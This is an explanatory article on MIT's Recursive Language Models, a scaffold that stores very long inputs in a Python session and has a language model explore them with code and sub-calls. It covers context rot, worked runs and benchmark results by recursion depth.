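# Recursive Language Models: MIT's method for very long inputs

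## Why long inputs are hard for language models

A recursive language model (RLM) is a program wrapped around an ordinary language model, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT or Claude, so that the model can work on texts far longer than it can take in at once. Alex L. Zhang and Omar Khattab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) introduced the method in a blog post in October 2025. Tim Kraska, also of MIT, joined them on the paper that followed, *Recursive Language Models* (2025). The leading models of late 2026 can accept the text of a very long book in one go, but they do not necessarily make full use of it.

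### Tokens and the context window

Language models work on tokens, the units into which software splits a text before the network processes it. A token can be a single character or a whole short word, and a long word is split into several tokens. According to Google's *Understand and count tokens*, a token is about four characters, and 100 tokens are 60 to 80 English words. The usual rule of thumb is three quarters of a word per token. Providers charge by the token for both input and output.

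The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle at once. *Context windows*, a documentation page from Claude's developer, Anthropic, likens it to a "working memory", distinct from the much larger body of text the company trained the model on. Everything in a request takes up room in the window, including standing instructions, every earlier message in the conversation, and attached documents and images. The answer also takes up room, as does any reasoning the model writes out beforehand. If the input alone is too big, Anthropic's service returns an error rather than processing the part that fits.

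Context windows in late 2026 typically hold about a million tokens, which is roughly 750,000 words, or a 1,500-page book. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives that figure for all four of the company's current models, from Claude Fable 5.2 to the cheap, fast Haiku 5.5. OpenAI's *Compare models* lists 1,050,000 tokens for each of its two latest models, and AI Toolbox (2026), a company that sells browser extensions for chatbots, lists 1,048,576 for Google's Gemini 4 models. Users can put in slightly less than the advertised number because input and output share the window. GPT-6 Astra accepts at most 922,000 input tokens out of its 1,050,000, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Consumer apps can have much smaller windows. AI Toolbox lists 32,000 tokens for the Gemini app without a paid plan.

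GPT-5, the 2025 OpenAI model that serves as the main model in the RLM experiments, accepted up to 272,000 tokens of input, or around 200,000 words. Some sources give 400,000 tokens for models of this family. Blackbox AI's *GPT-5.2 context limits* explains that for GPT-5.2, a close successor, the larger figure includes 128,000 tokens of output. The newest models accept more than three times as much text as GPT-5 did, but still far less than the longest inputs in the MIT paper, which run from 6 to 11 million tokens. Zhang and colleagues expect models on long-running jobs to have to process tens or even hundreds of millions.

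### Context rot

A long input may not fit in a model's context window, but accuracy also falls as the input grows, even when it fits comfortably. This decline is called context rot. Anthropic, which sells models with million-token windows, describes it in its documentation as a general property of long contexts.

How quickly performance declines as inputs grow depends heavily on the task. In a needle-in-a-haystack test, the tester hides one fact, such as a number, in a large amount of unrelated text and then asks the model for it. Zhang and colleagues report that frontier models now pass this test reliably, even with more than a million tokens of text. The same models struggle at much shorter lengths on OOLONG, a benchmark whose answers depend on nearly every line of the input. One part of OOLONG uses a long list of short questions, each belonging to some category, and a typical task would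 be to count how many ask about a place. No keyword marks those questions, so the model has to judge each line by its meaning and keep an accurate count. GPT-5 passes the needle test easily, but it scored only 44 out of 100 on OOLONG tasks of 131,000 tokens, less than half the length it could accept.

The tasks differ in how much of the text matters. The haystack test has only one relevant sentence, however long the text is. In the counting task, the work grows in proportion to the length. Questions about pairs of lines require even more work, because a list of 1,000 lines contains 499,500 pairs. Zhang and colleagues wrote a set of pair questions for their experiments, and GPT-5 scored close to zero on them at 32,000 tokens, less than an eighth of its limit. Tasks like these, where the answer depends on nearly every line or pair of lines, are called information-dense.

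The MIT researchers therefore hypothesize that no single length marks the limit up to which a model works well, because the effective window shrinks as the task gets denser. Their evidence comes from a handful of benchmarks. OpenAI has also replaced GPT-5 several times since, so the exact lengths at which performance collapses will have changed. The distinction between finding and counting is still useful for reading vendors' claims. Google Cloud's *Long context*, for instance, advertises "near-perfect retrieval" of over 99% across Gemini's million-token window. That figure could be correct, but it doesn't measure whether Gemini can count reliably across the same text.

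### The usual remedies

In an essay on the MIT paper, Antoine Buteau writes that the industry's answer to long context "has mostly been more context". Developers lengthened the context window from thousands of tokens to hundreds of thousands and then to millions. When that wasn't enough, they turned to summarizing and search.

A longer context window is the simplest remedy for users, who have nothing to learn or set up, but it is expensive for developers. Very long texts are rare in training data, so building the ability into a model means retraining it, enlarging it and assembling special datasets, according to slides from a Stanford session, *Recursive Language Models* (2026). Users may also pay more. The price list in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* puts input at $10 per million tokens, but the rate doubles for the whole request once a prompt passes 272,000 tokens. A prompt of 270,000 tokens therefore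 costs $2.70 and one of 900,000 costs $18, for input alone. Anthropic, by contrast, bills long requests at its standard rate. A more basic problem is that a larger window raises the limit on length but doesn't by itself stop the model's performance from declining as the input grows, which is known as context rot.

Compaction means replacing earlier text with a summary whenever the window fills, to free up room. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* explains that Claude's chat app summarizes earlier messages as a conversation nears the limit, which lets most conversations continue indefinitely. In one of Anthropic's apps, the Sonnet 5 model compacts at 500,000 tokens, although its window holds a million.

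Compaction loses detail because a model must decide what to drop before it is clear what will matter later. Zhang and colleagues argue that this makes compaction a poor fit for tasks that need dense access to many parts of the input. The objection is stronger for some of these tasks than for others. If the model knows from the start that it has to count the questions about places, it can keep a running total in its summary and lose little. For a question about pairs, the model usually can't take this shortcut, because any early line might match a much later one, so the summary would have to keep nearly everything. Compaction also suits conversations, which grow gradually, better than a single document that is already over the limit. Software can feed in such a document a chunk at a time, but detail is still lost.

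Retrieval leaves most of the text out of the model's context window. A search program goes through the collection and gives the model only the best matches. The most common form is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which Anthropic uses for "projects", folders of documents that may be too large for Claude to read at once. Retrieval takes little compute and works on huge collections, but poor matches limit the quality of the answers. BM25, a standard method that Zhang and colleagues use for comparison, ranks passages by the words they share with the query, so a passage that gives the answer in different words may never reach the model. Searching by meaning reduces that problem, but it does not help much with the counting task, where every line is relevant. Zhang and colleagues gave their comparison system a search tool only on the tasks where they thought one was appropriate.

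### Scaffolds, REPLs and the idea of an RLM

Neither compaction nor retrieval requires any change to the neural network. Both can run in a scaffold (some sources say "harness"), the ordinary software around a model that controls what the model sees and what happens to its output. A language model on its own only turns text into more text. For it to search a database, a program has to recognise the request in the model's output, run the search and paste the results into the model's next input. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code work this way, with a scaffold that lets the model open files and run commands.

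The other ingredient is a REPL, short for read-eval-print loop. This is a programming session that runs a piece of code, prints the result and waits for the next piece, keeping its variables in between. Programmers use one to explore data. For example, someone who has loaded a novel into a variable called `book` can type `len(book)` to count its characters, then `book.count("whale")` to see how often "whale" occurs. The session prints only the two numbers, not the text. This is useful for a model with a limited window, since a printed result is often tiny compared with the data behind it.

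An RLM is a scaffold that puts the long input into a REPL instead of the context window. The model gets some general facts about the input, such as its length, and writes code to inspect it, split it up and call a language model on any piece that needs actual reading. It reads the code's output and writes more code until it has an answer. Like a plain model, an RLM takes in text and returns text, but the input can be any length, because the window only limits what the model can take in during one call. According to Zhang and colleagues, this distinguishes RLMs from several earlier systems that let a model hand parts of a task to further model calls, since those systems still needed the input to fit into the underlying model's window.

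An RLM "wraps an existing language model" together with an environment that can manipulate the prompt, as a commenter wrote in the Hacker News discussion *Recursive Language Models (RLMs)* (2025). It is not a new neural network. For their first experiments, Zhang and colleagues used unmodified versions of GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder, a large open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They gave both the same instructions, except for one extra line to warn Qwen3-Coder against making too many calls. A model can be trained specially for the role, but the method does not depend on it. An RLM therefore inherits the weaknesses of the underlying model, including context rot. The hope is that each call handles a text short enough for context rot not to matter.

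In the first version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues name out-of-core algorithms, which process data larger than a computer's main memory, as the inspiration for RLMs. To sort a file too big for memory, for example, a program can load one part at a time, sort it and write it back to disk, then merge the sorted parts. In an RLM, the context window corresponds to the small, fast memory and the REPL to the disk. The comparison is imperfect because a sorting program follows a fixed procedure known to give the right result, whereas the model in an RLM has to devise a new procedure for each input and may choose a bad one.

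### The blog post and the three versions of the paper

The idea first appeared in a blog post six weeks into Zhang's first year of graduate school, according to *Alex L. Zhang*, a short profile in Scientific American. The profile gives the year as 2024, which must be a mistake, because the Hacker News discussion of the post dates from 15 October 2025 and mentions results with GPT-5-mini, which OpenAI had not released in 2024.

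The full paper followed on 31 December 2025 on arXiv, a public server for research papers. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab posted a second version on 28 January 2026 and a third in May, which Buteau dates to the 11th. The versions differ in ways that matter to anyone quoting the work. The first compares RLMs with plain models, compaction, and an agent that runs code and can search, and it allows at most one level of calls below the main model. By the third version, they had added comparisons with coding agents such as Claude Code, deeper levels of calls, a test of long reasoning, and experiments in training models for use in RLMs.

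## How the input becomes a variable that the model explores with code

Programmers can switch from an ordinary language model to an RLM by replacing the call `llm.completion(prompt)` with `rlm.completion(prompt)`, according to *Recursive Language Models (RLMs)*, the official software library's page. Algorithm 1 in Zhang and colleagues' paper outlines in pseudocode what happens inside the new call.

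### The loop

Algorithm 1 needs a language model and a prompt, which can be any length. The model that receives the question and writes the code is the root model. The steps are:

1. The scaffold starts a Python session and stores the whole prompt there as a variable. In the experiments, its name is `context`.
2. The scaffold adds a function to the session that lets the root model's code call a language model on any piece of text. Such a call is a sub-call.
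3. The scaffold starts a history, which is the text the root model will read. At first this holds only some facts about the prompt, such as its length, its opening characters and how to get at the rest.
4. The root model reads the history and writes some code.
5. The session runs the code, keeps any variables it creates and collects whatever it prints.
6. The scaffold adds the code to the history, along with a shortened version of the printed output.
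7. If the code has set a variable called `Final`, the scaffold returns its value as the answer. Otherwise the loop goes back to step 4.

The facts in step 3 take up about the same space however long the prompt is, so the root model always starts with a nearly empty context window. The model needs the question to guide its search, so in the experiments the question, which is short, goes directly into the window and only the long text stays in the variable.

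For example, one run on a pair question used Qwen3-Coder as the root model and a text of 76,803 characters as the input. In the first few turns of the loop, the model printed the text's length and first 500 characters, which stated that the text contained 787 general-knowledge questions, one per line. It then split the text at the line breaks, counted 794 lines and printed the first ten. These showed that each entry had a date, a user number and a question. The model had read only a small part of the text, but this was enough for it to write code that would process every line.

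GPT-5 tends to write one block of code per turn and wait for the result, whereas Qwen3-Coder often writes several before seeing what the first one prints. DSPy, an open-source toolkit for building software on language models, includes a version of the loop called *RLM* that allows only one block per turn. It also instructs the model to explore first and take small steps, so that each turn can build on what the previous one printed.

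By default, the official library runs the model's code on the user's own machine, in the same process as the RLM. The developers think this is reasonable for low-risk jobs such as benchmarking but advise against it for production systems, where malicious users may be able to influence the prompt. The library can also run the code in a container or on a separate machine in the cloud.

### Two ways to give an answer

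Algorithm 1 stops when the code sets `Final`. In the experiments, the root model ends the run by writing one of two tags: `FINAL(...)`, which contains the answer itself, or `FINAL_VAR(...)`, which names a variable in the Python session whose value the scaffold returns.

`FINAL` works well for a name or a number. The model has to write out everything inside the brackets, so the answer can't be longer than the model's output limit. `FINAL_VAR` removes that limit because code can assemble the answer. In one run on the pair questions, the code gathered 10,731 pairs of user numbers, joined them into a string and printed the total and the first five pairs. The model then passed the variable's name to `FINAL_VAR`. At about 15 characters per pair, the answer came to some 160,000 characters, all produced by a few lines of Python that the model had written.

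That answer would still have fit in GPT-5's context window. But a loop can keep adding to a variable until the computer runs out of memory, and the variable can also hold text from sub-calls. The final answer can therefore be much longer than any single call could produce or even read.

The tags are unreliable. Zhang and colleagues report that models sometimes submit a plan as the final answer, or build a good answer in a variable and then return something else.

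### Why the model sees only part of its output

When the root model's code prints something, the scaffold adds only a brief opening of the output to the history, plus facts such as its full length. Otherwise, running `print(context)` would put the whole input into the context window. Zhang and colleagues consider this limit central to the design because it forces the model to keep long texts in variables and work on them with code or sub-calls.

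The cut also determines how long a run can last. If the context window holds K tokens and each turn adds at most c tokens to the history, the root model can take at most K/c turns before filling it. For GPT-5, K is 272,000, so at 2,000 tokens per turn the limit is 272,000 / 2,000 = 136 turns. At 10,000 tokens per turn, the model would see more each time but could take only 27 turns. The true figures are slightly lower because the instructions also take up room.

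Over the whole run, the root model can read at most 272,000 tokens, or about 3% of an input of 8.3 million tokens. This limits how many times it can look at a result and change its plan. The RLM as a whole can process more text than that, because the code in a single turn can search the entire input or launch any number of sub-calls.

Zhang and colleagues do not consider this a fundamental limit, since a scaffold could move the history into a variable too. The official library now has an option to summarize the history when it grows long. This is compaction, which loses detail when applied to a long document. It should do less harm here because the input is still intact in the Python session, so the model can look up details again if the summary leaves them out.

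In practice, users often set a far lower limit. DSPy's version has a setting for the maximum number of turns. The blog post *Handling Your Long Context Today & Designing Your Agent Tomorrow* (2026) describes a run in which the root model, Kimi K2, had five turns to find the celebrities named most often in requests to an image generator. According to the post, every `print` adds text to the model's context. A model that prints too much can therefore bring back some of the context rot that the method is supposed to avoid.

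### A similar design that works less well

Zhang and colleagues contrast their method with Algorithm 2, their example of a weaker design. Algorithm 2 has three flaws, although it appears to have everything an RLM has. A model works in a loop, and on each turn it can run code, search, hand a question to another model or finish.

The scaffold in Algorithm 2 puts the user's prompt directly into the history, so the prompt has to fit into the context window. Once the history overflows, the scaffold has to compact it. The search tool can bring in outside material, but it doesn't make room for a prompt that is too long.

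The way Algorithm 2 finishes is also a problem, because the model has to write out its whole answer in the "finish" action, as if it had `FINAL` but not `FINAL_VAR`. For an answer of 10,731 pairs, the model would have to write every pair without losing its place.

The remaining flaw is that the model can run code and call another model, but its code cannot make the calls. To get a separate judgment on each of 1,000 lines, the model has to write 1,000 requests one after another, and each request and reply adds to the history. In an RLM, the root model writes a short loop that makes all 1,000 calls and stores the replies in a list. Zhang and colleagues regard this as perhaps the most important difference.

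Algorithm 2 is a simplified baseline, but CodeAct, one of the systems in the experiments, comes close to it. CodeAct is an agent that alternates between reasoning and running code, and it receives the input directly in its context window. Its instructions say that each block of code runs in a fresh environment and must contain all the data it needs, so to count something in the input with code, the agent first has to copy the relevant text into the code, token by token. The instructions also say that variables persist from one block to the next, a contradiction that may have confused the agent. Coding agents such as Claude Code are a harder comparison. If the long text is already in a file, they can search it without reading it all, so the first objection to Algorithm 2 does not apply to them.

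### What the instructions tell the model

GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder had no training in acting as the root model, so Zhang and colleagues explained the role in a system prompt, the instructions a model reads first. They used the same prompt for every benchmark and did not tune it to any of them.

The prompt first gives the input's data type, its total length in characters and the length of each chunk. In the experiments, unlike in Algorithm 1, this description does not include the input's opening characters, which models usually print in the first turn. The prompt then introduces the `context` variable, the function for making sub-calls and the `print` command. It warns that the model will see only truncated output, and recommends using variables as "buffers" to build up the answer.

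Most of the remaining text consists of worked examples in Python. One uses a sub-call to look for a "magic number" in the first 10,000 characters of a text. Another goes through a Harry Potter novel section by section, keeping notes, to find out whether Gryffindor won the House Cup. A third runs a question about *The Great Gatsby*'s author on one chunk of text after another, then combines the answers with a last call. Its stated number of chunks is five, but the code makes ten. The final example splits a document at its headings and summarizes each part.

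The prompt also urges the model to look through the entire input before answering, to carry out its plan immediately instead of just announcing it, and to remember to answer the original question. Presumably, it includes these instructions because models had failed to do these things.

Zhang and colleagues list four components in their documentation, and ordinary software handles two of them, the session and the variable. The instructions can encourage the model to explore the text sensibly, but whether it does so depends on the model.

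### One run from start to finish

A GPT-5 run on query 74 of BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of research questions, shows how the parts work together. Most of the benchmark's questions require facts from several documents. Zhang and colleagues supplied 1,000 documents for each question, including those with the necessary evidence. For query 74, the documents came to 8.3 million tokens, about 30 times as much as GPT-5 can accept.

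The task is to name the winner of a beauty pageant held at the thirteenth anniversary of a town's yearly festival. The festival began between 1995 and 2005 and is named after a stew. The question doesn't name the stew, but describes it as a vegetable stew with fish and a salty condiment. The anniversary also included a competition between festivals from the region, and all three winners came from the same province.

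GPT-5 starts by searching the documents instead of reading them. Its first block of code defines a function that looks for a word in the collection and returns the text around it, then runs this function on nine search terms. Some of them, such as "festival" and "beauty pageant", come from the question. Others do not, including "dinengdeng", a vegetable stew from the northern Philippines; "bagoong", the fermented fish that gives the stew its salty taste; "Agoo", a town; and "La Union", the town's province. GPT-5 evidently identified the stew from the description and guessed which town celebrates it.

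For each term, the function returns up to five matches, with 400 characters of text on either side. The nine terms together return at most about 36,000 characters, or 9,000 tokens, which is roughly a thousandth of the collection. The search takes less than a fifth of a second and costs almost nothing because it doesn't use a language model.

One of the matches is in document 6, which is the seventh document because Python counts from zero. On its next turn, the root model sends the whole document to a sub-call with questions about the festival, the anniversary, the competition and the pageant. In this experiment, the sub-calls go to GPT-5-mini, a cheaper model. According to the reply, the article is about the 2017 Dinengdeng Festival in Agoo, which has been going "for 13 years now". The winners of the competition were three festivals from La Union, and the winner of the pageant, Miss Agoo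 2017, was Maria Camille Dalmacio. The code saves this reply in a variable called `answer6` and prints it so that the root model can read it.

The details match the question, but before answering, GPT-5 has another sub-call reread the article and report the year, the anniversary, the pageant and the winner in a fixed format. A further sub-call removes the winner's middle name, because the answer should include only the first and last names. The root model then gives the correct final answer, "Maria Dalmacio".

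The whole run cost $0.079. At the price Zhang and colleagues give for GPT-5-mini, reading all 8.3 million tokens once would have cost about $2, assuming the model could accept that many. Apart from the short excerpts, the models read only one document, the article about Agoo.

This run is one of the method's simpler successes. On this benchmark, the RLM with GPT-5 cost $0.99 per question on average, more than twelve times as much as this run, so most questions must have taken much more work. The check at the end is also fairly weak, because the second reading covers the same article with almost the same questions as the first. It could have caught a misread name, but if GPT-5 had picked the wrong festival, rereading the article about it would probably not have revealed the mistake.

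### Habits that recur across runs

Zhang and colleagues examined the records of many runs and found several recurring behaviors. One is peeking, in which the root model prints a few lines of the input and uses them to choose its next step. Another is keyword search, as in the search for the stew. The paper describes these searches as regex queries, meaning searches for patterns of characters, though the code for query 74 only matches exact strings, ignoring capitalization.

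When the model has to process the whole input, it cuts it into even chunks. Qwen3-Coder divided its 794 lines of questions into eight batches of up to 100 and sent each batch to a sub-call for sorting into categories. Zhang and colleagues saw no method of dividing the text more sophisticated than even chunks and keyword searches. Even chunks are adequate for a list of unrelated questions but riskier for a novel or a contract, where a cut can separate a sentence from the one that explains it.

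Models also check their answers before submitting them. Some use a sub-call on a short piece of text, which avoids context rot, and others use only code. Models can check too much. In one run, the model kept redoing a finished answer and then submitted a wrong one.

Zhang and colleagues call these patterns "emergent" because nobody had trained the models to work this way, but peeking and chunking are at least partly a matter of following instructions. The system prompt includes instructions to look at the input first, work out how to divide it into chunks and ask a question about each chunk, along with examples of how to do so. Keyword search is a better candidate for emergent behavior. None of the examples in the full prompt shows a model searching for words it has guessed, which is the step that made query 74 so cheap.

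### The dependence on good search words

Keyword search saves reading only if the model's search terms appear in the right document. In the code for query 74, the function stops after five matches for each term, and all five can come from the same document. A common word like "festival" may reach that limit near the start of the collection, leaving hundreds of documents unsearched for that term. "Miss", which GPT-5 included because of the pageant, is even worse because the function ignores capitals and also matches the letters inside words like "missing" and "commission". A rare word such as "dinengdeng" is far more useful because the function will search all 1,000 documents if necessary, and almost any match will be relevant.

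GPT-5 could supply that word only because it knew about Filipino cooking. A model without that knowledge would have had to search with the vague terms in the question. It could still have succeeded, since the loop lets it read the first results, pick up new words from them and search again, an advantage over a system that searches only once. But when a search returns nothing, the model can't tell whether the fact is missing from the collection or is worded differently there.

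On BrowseComp-Plus, the RLM with GPT-5 answered 91% of the questions correctly, so its guesses must usually have been good enough, or it recovered from the bad ones. But Query 74 concerns a public festival, which the model may well have encountered in training. A company's internal files are likely to be harder because they are full of project names and abbreviations that don't appear in training data. The root model would have to peek at more of those files before it could choose useful search terms.

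A keyword search isn't enough for some tasks, such as counting the questions about places. Code can split the list into lines and keep the count, but a language model still has to read every line.

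## How the model calls other models on pieces of the input

When a text needs actual reading, the root model writes code that hands pieces of it to other models.

### Two kinds of sub-call

In the Python session, the root model's code makes a sub-call by passing text to a function, `llm_query`. The scaffold sends the text to a language model, and the function returns the reply as a string that the code can store, search or combine with other replies. According to the official library's page, *Recursive Language Models (RLMs)*, if the session runs on a separate cloud machine, the function passes the request back to the computer running the RLM.

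`llm_query` makes one plain model call. The model it calls has no session and can't see the `context` variable, so it knows only what the code put in the request. For example, a request to label 100 questions has to include the possible labels. In their system prompt, Zhang and colleagues put the limit at about 500,000 characters per call, or about 125,000 tokens, and suggest including ten documents in each call.

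`rlm_query` starts a new RLM. It takes a text and a question, stores the text in a fresh Python session and runs the same loop, so the new model can explore the text with code and make its own sub-calls. Only its final answer returns to the session that made the call. The prompt recommends `rlm_query` for tasks that need several steps, such as finding the key themes in 500 documents, and the faster, cheaper `llm_query` for summarizing a passage or extracting a fact.

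The maximum recursion depth determines which of the two functions the code can use. At depth 0 it can use neither. At depth 1 it can call plain models, and at depth 2 it can also start RLMs whose own code calls plain models. Depth 3 adds one more level. At the lowest level, `rlm_query` turns into `llm_query`, so the chain of calls always ends.

In programming, a recursive function is one that calls itself. An RLM calls itself only at depth 2 or more, and the paper's default is depth 1. One level is enough to read an input of any length, because a loop can make as many plain calls as it needs. Further levels are for pieces that are too complicated for a single call.

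In the GPT-5 experiments, the sub-calls went to the cheaper GPT-5-mini, which Zhang and colleagues found to be a good balance between ability and cost. When every line of the input matters, sub-calls process most of the text, so their price strongly affects the total cost. They are also easier, since a plain sub-call is an ordinary request about a fairly short text, while the root model has to plan, write working code and interpret the results. The main results don't include GPT-5 calling itself, as Qwen3-Coder did, so it is unclear how much accuracy is lost by using the cheaper model.

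### Loops instead of written requests

Zhang and colleagues use the term symbolic recursion for sub-calls that code makes on pieces of text that the code itself has selected. The model refers to a piece by a symbol, such as `lines[0:100]`, and doesn't have to repeat the text. This simplified example labels a whole list of questions:

```python
labels = []
for start in range(0, len(lines), 100):
    piece = "\n".join(lines[start:start + 100])
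    labels.append(llm_query(instructions + piece))
```

For a list of a million lines, the loop makes 10,000 calls, but the root model still writes only these four lines of code.

An agent that has to write out each delegated task, as in Algorithm 2, can delegate only a few in practice. One OOLONG input contains 3,182 questions in roughly 131,000 tokens. To delegate them one at a time, the agent would have to copy the entire input, which is more than GPT-5.2 can write in a single response. Zhang and colleagues make this criticism of several earlier systems in which a model hands work to copies of itself.

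Most agent systems treat sub-agents as a tool outside the REPL, according to Stanford's slides on the method, *Recursive LM* (2026). The model typically requests a tool in JSON, a structured text format. The official library's developers want the model to call sub-agents, and tools in general, as functions in code instead.

Runkle (2026), in *How to Use RLMs in Deep Agents*, describes how to use RLMs in an agent framework from the company LangChain. The example task is to find the average deal size across 10,000 transcripts of sales calls. An agent that goes through the transcripts turn by turn has to keep a running total in its context window, and the total may drift as the count grows. An RLM uses code to add the amounts. This is a vendor's illustration and not a measured result, but the reasoning is sound, since a total stored in a Python variable doesn't drift. The total will still be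 wrong if a sub-call misreads the amount of a deal, because the code adds whatever amount the sub-call reports.

### How the work grows with the length of the input

How useful a loop is depends on how many judgments a task requires. The table gives this number for two OOLONG inputs, one about four times as long as the other.

| What the answer depends on | 787 questions (about 32,000 tokens) | 3,182 questions (about 131,000 tokens) |
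|---|---:|---:|
| One fact | 1 | 1 |
| Every line | 787 | 3,182 |
| Every pair of lines | 309,291 | 5,060,971 |

An input of n lines has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of lines, so an input four times as long has about sixteen times as many pairs. The work is O(1) for a task that needs one fact, O(n) for one that needs every line, and O(n²) for one that needs every pair. A nested loop can go through all the pairs, which is why Zhang and colleagues say that the number of calls an RLM launches can grow with the square of the input's length.

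"Recursive Language Models" introduces OOLONG-Pairs, a set of 20 questions about pairs. A typical task is to find all pairs of users who have both asked about a place or an abbreviation. The model has to list the pairs because counting them would be too easy. If 131 users qualify, the number of pairs is 131 × 130 / 2.

A language model doesn't have to judge every pair of users to produce the list. In all 20 questions, the condition for a pair consists of separate conditions on each user, such as having asked at least one question about a place. Once the lines have labels, ordinary code can find the users who meet each condition and pair them. The answer can grow with the square of the input's length, while the amount of text to read grows only in proportion to it.

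Some real tasks would be harder. To find every contradiction among 787 witness statements, a model might have to compare the statements two at a time, which could take up to 309,291 sub-calls. A high score on OOLONG-Pairs shows that an RLM can label lines and write code to combine the labels, but not that the method is practical when each pair needs its own judgment.

### A pair question worked through

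The division of labor is clear in Qwen3-Coder's run on query 3 of OOLONG-Pairs, the one that began by printing the length of a 76,803-character text. The task is to list all pairs of users in which both have asked at least one question in either of two categories, "abbreviation" or "description and abstract concept". For example, "What does IOC stand for?" is an "abbreviation" question.

After looking at the format, Qwen3-Coder wrote a function that puts a batch of questions into a request, along with descriptions of the six possible categories and an instruction to return one label per question. The eight sub-calls, on batches of up to 100 lines, took a total of 77 seconds. More code then grouped the labels by user number and picked out the 131 users with at least one question in either category.

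The rest needed no language model. In two thousandths of a second, the code sorted the user numbers and paired each one with all the later ones, giving 131 × 130 / 2 = 8,515 pairs. The answer, a list of about 128,000 characters, was two thirds longer than the text it was based on. The code stored the list in a variable called `final_result`.

At this point Qwen3-Coder only had to submit the variable. It tried to with `FINAL_VAR`, but the run didn't end. The model then checked the pairs, printed the first and last ones, and calculated some statistics. After that it started over, labeling the questions again with new sub-calls, and repeated the whole process five times. When the scaffold finally prompted it for an answer, it wrote one itself instead of submitting the variable, and the answer was wrong. The run cost $1.12.

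Zhang and colleagues think the likely causes are that they hadn't tuned the prompt for Qwen3-Coder and that the model hadn't been trained as an RLM. The sub-calls and the code may have worked perfectly. The root model made the mistake at the end, when it replaced a list assembled by code with one it wrote from its own context window.

The stored list's accuracy depended on the labels, though, and pair questions magnify labeling errors. If the sub-calls had missed 13 of the 131 users, the code would have found 90% of the users but only 6,903 of the 8,515 pairs, or 81%. Including one extra user by mistake would have added 131 wrong pairs. The benchmark's score penalizes both kinds of error, so a run that submits the right variable can still lose many points because of a few bad labels.

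### How finely to divide the text

The root model also sets how much text goes into each sub-call. Large pieces require fewer calls but bring back the risk of context rot, while small ones are easier to read accurately but can require thousands of calls. On simple tasks, Zhang and colleagues saw GPT-5 make around ten sub-calls where Qwen3-Coder made hundreds or thousands. Qwen3-Coder's correct runs on OOLONG averaged 500 sub-calls.

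The extra line in Qwen3-Coder's prompt was supposed to prevent this, but it is confusing. It recommends about 200,000 characters per call, then gives the example of dividing 1,000 lines into chunks of five, which makes 200 calls. In the OOLONG data, five lines are only about 500 characters.

On query 212 of OOLONG, Qwen3-Coder had to determine which of two categories was more common among 3,182 questions. It first wrote a function that made a separate sub-call for every line, then switched to batches of 30, using the line-by-line function only if a batch failed. The main step made 382 sub-calls. The answer was correct, but Zhang and colleagues say the model could probably have reached it with far fewer. More seriously, the loop stopped after 1,000 questions, less than a third of the list, although the task explicitly ruled out estimates. A sample can be enough to tell which of two categories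 is larger, but it would have failed if the question had asked for an exact count.

GPT-5 used sub-calls differently when asked which of four statements correctly described how the software in a 900,000-token codebase worked. It divided the code into parts, asked a sub-call to look for clues in each, and gave the clues to a last sub-call, which chose the correct statement. This approach suits questions whose answer depends on a few places in the text, because most of the replies can be very short. It would work badly if the clues only made sense when read together.

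The model's first attempt at dividing a task has a large effect on the result. Zhang and colleagues tested this on OOLONG by changing the worked examples in GPT-5's system prompt. Including examples of RLM runs improved first attempts and led to much better scores, even when the examples were unrelated to the task. GPT-5 often recovered from a bad first attempt, but it was more likely to succeed after a good one.

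### What changes with recursion depth

For the third version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues ran the same four benchmarks with maximum depths from 0 to 3. CodeQA consists of multiple-choice questions about collections of program code, like the one in the previous example. All scores are out of 100.

| Root model and benchmark | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5, CodeQA | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
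| GPT-5, BrowseComp-Plus | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| GPT-5, OOLONG | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, OOLONG-Pairs | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, CodeQA | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, BrowseComp-Plus | 46.0 | 44.7 | 68.0 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG-Pairs | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |

At depth 0, the root model makes no sub-calls. It can search and cut up the text with code, but it has to do all the reading itself. GPT-5 still scored 88.0 on BrowseComp-Plus this way, on inputs far too long for its context window, and sub-calls added only three or four points. The answers are in a few documents, which the root model can read directly once a keyword search has found them.

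OOLONG, by contrast, requires a judgment about every line. GPT-5 scored 44.0 as a plain model with the whole text in its context window, 36.0 at depth 0, and 56.0 once it could make sub-calls. Zhang and colleagues report that without sub-calls the models resorted to keyword rules. Such a rule might count every question beginning with "Where" as one about a place, and so miss "What city hosted the Olympics?". Moving the text out of the context window can therefore lower scores if the model has no good way to read it afterward.

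On OOLONG-Pairs, code alone raised GPT-5's score from close to zero to 43.9, presumably because the model could use it to assemble the list of pairs. Plain sub-calls raised the score to 58.0, and the deeper settings raised it to 65.5 and 76.0. These last two gains are the paper's best evidence for recursion in the strict sense, where RLMs call RLMs.

The evidence that extra depth improves the scores is limited. The benchmark has only 20 questions, so one question that goes from complete failure to a perfect score raises the average by five points, and the results table gives no margin of error. The depth setting is also only a maximum. The model chooses between `llm_query` and `rlm_query`, and Zhang and colleagues report the number of sub-calls only for depth 1, so it is hard to know how much of the extra depth GPT-5 used. It isn't obvious why a text of 32,000 tokens, which fits easily into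 a single call, would benefit from three levels. The system prompt also changes between depths 1 and 2, adding advice on when to use each function, and some of the improvement could come from that advice.

On the other benchmarks, GPT-5 gained little from going beyond depth 1. OOLONG has 50 tasks, so the rise from 56.0 to 58.0 amounts to one more correct answer. The CodeQA score rose four points at depth 2, then fell back to its depth 0 level at depth 3.

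### Why deeper calls hurt Qwen3-Coder

Qwen3-Coder did best on CodeQA without sub-calls, scoring 66.0, and its score fell with each added level of sub-calls. One possible reason is that code is easy to search, since a function has the same name wherever it appears, while dividing the code among sub-calls can separate a function from the places that use it. But GPT-5 did slightly better with sub-calls on the same questions, so the benchmark alone can't explain the difference. On OOLONG, Qwen3-Coder benefited from plain sub-calls, but its score dropped from 48.0 at depth 1 to 26.0 at depth 2.

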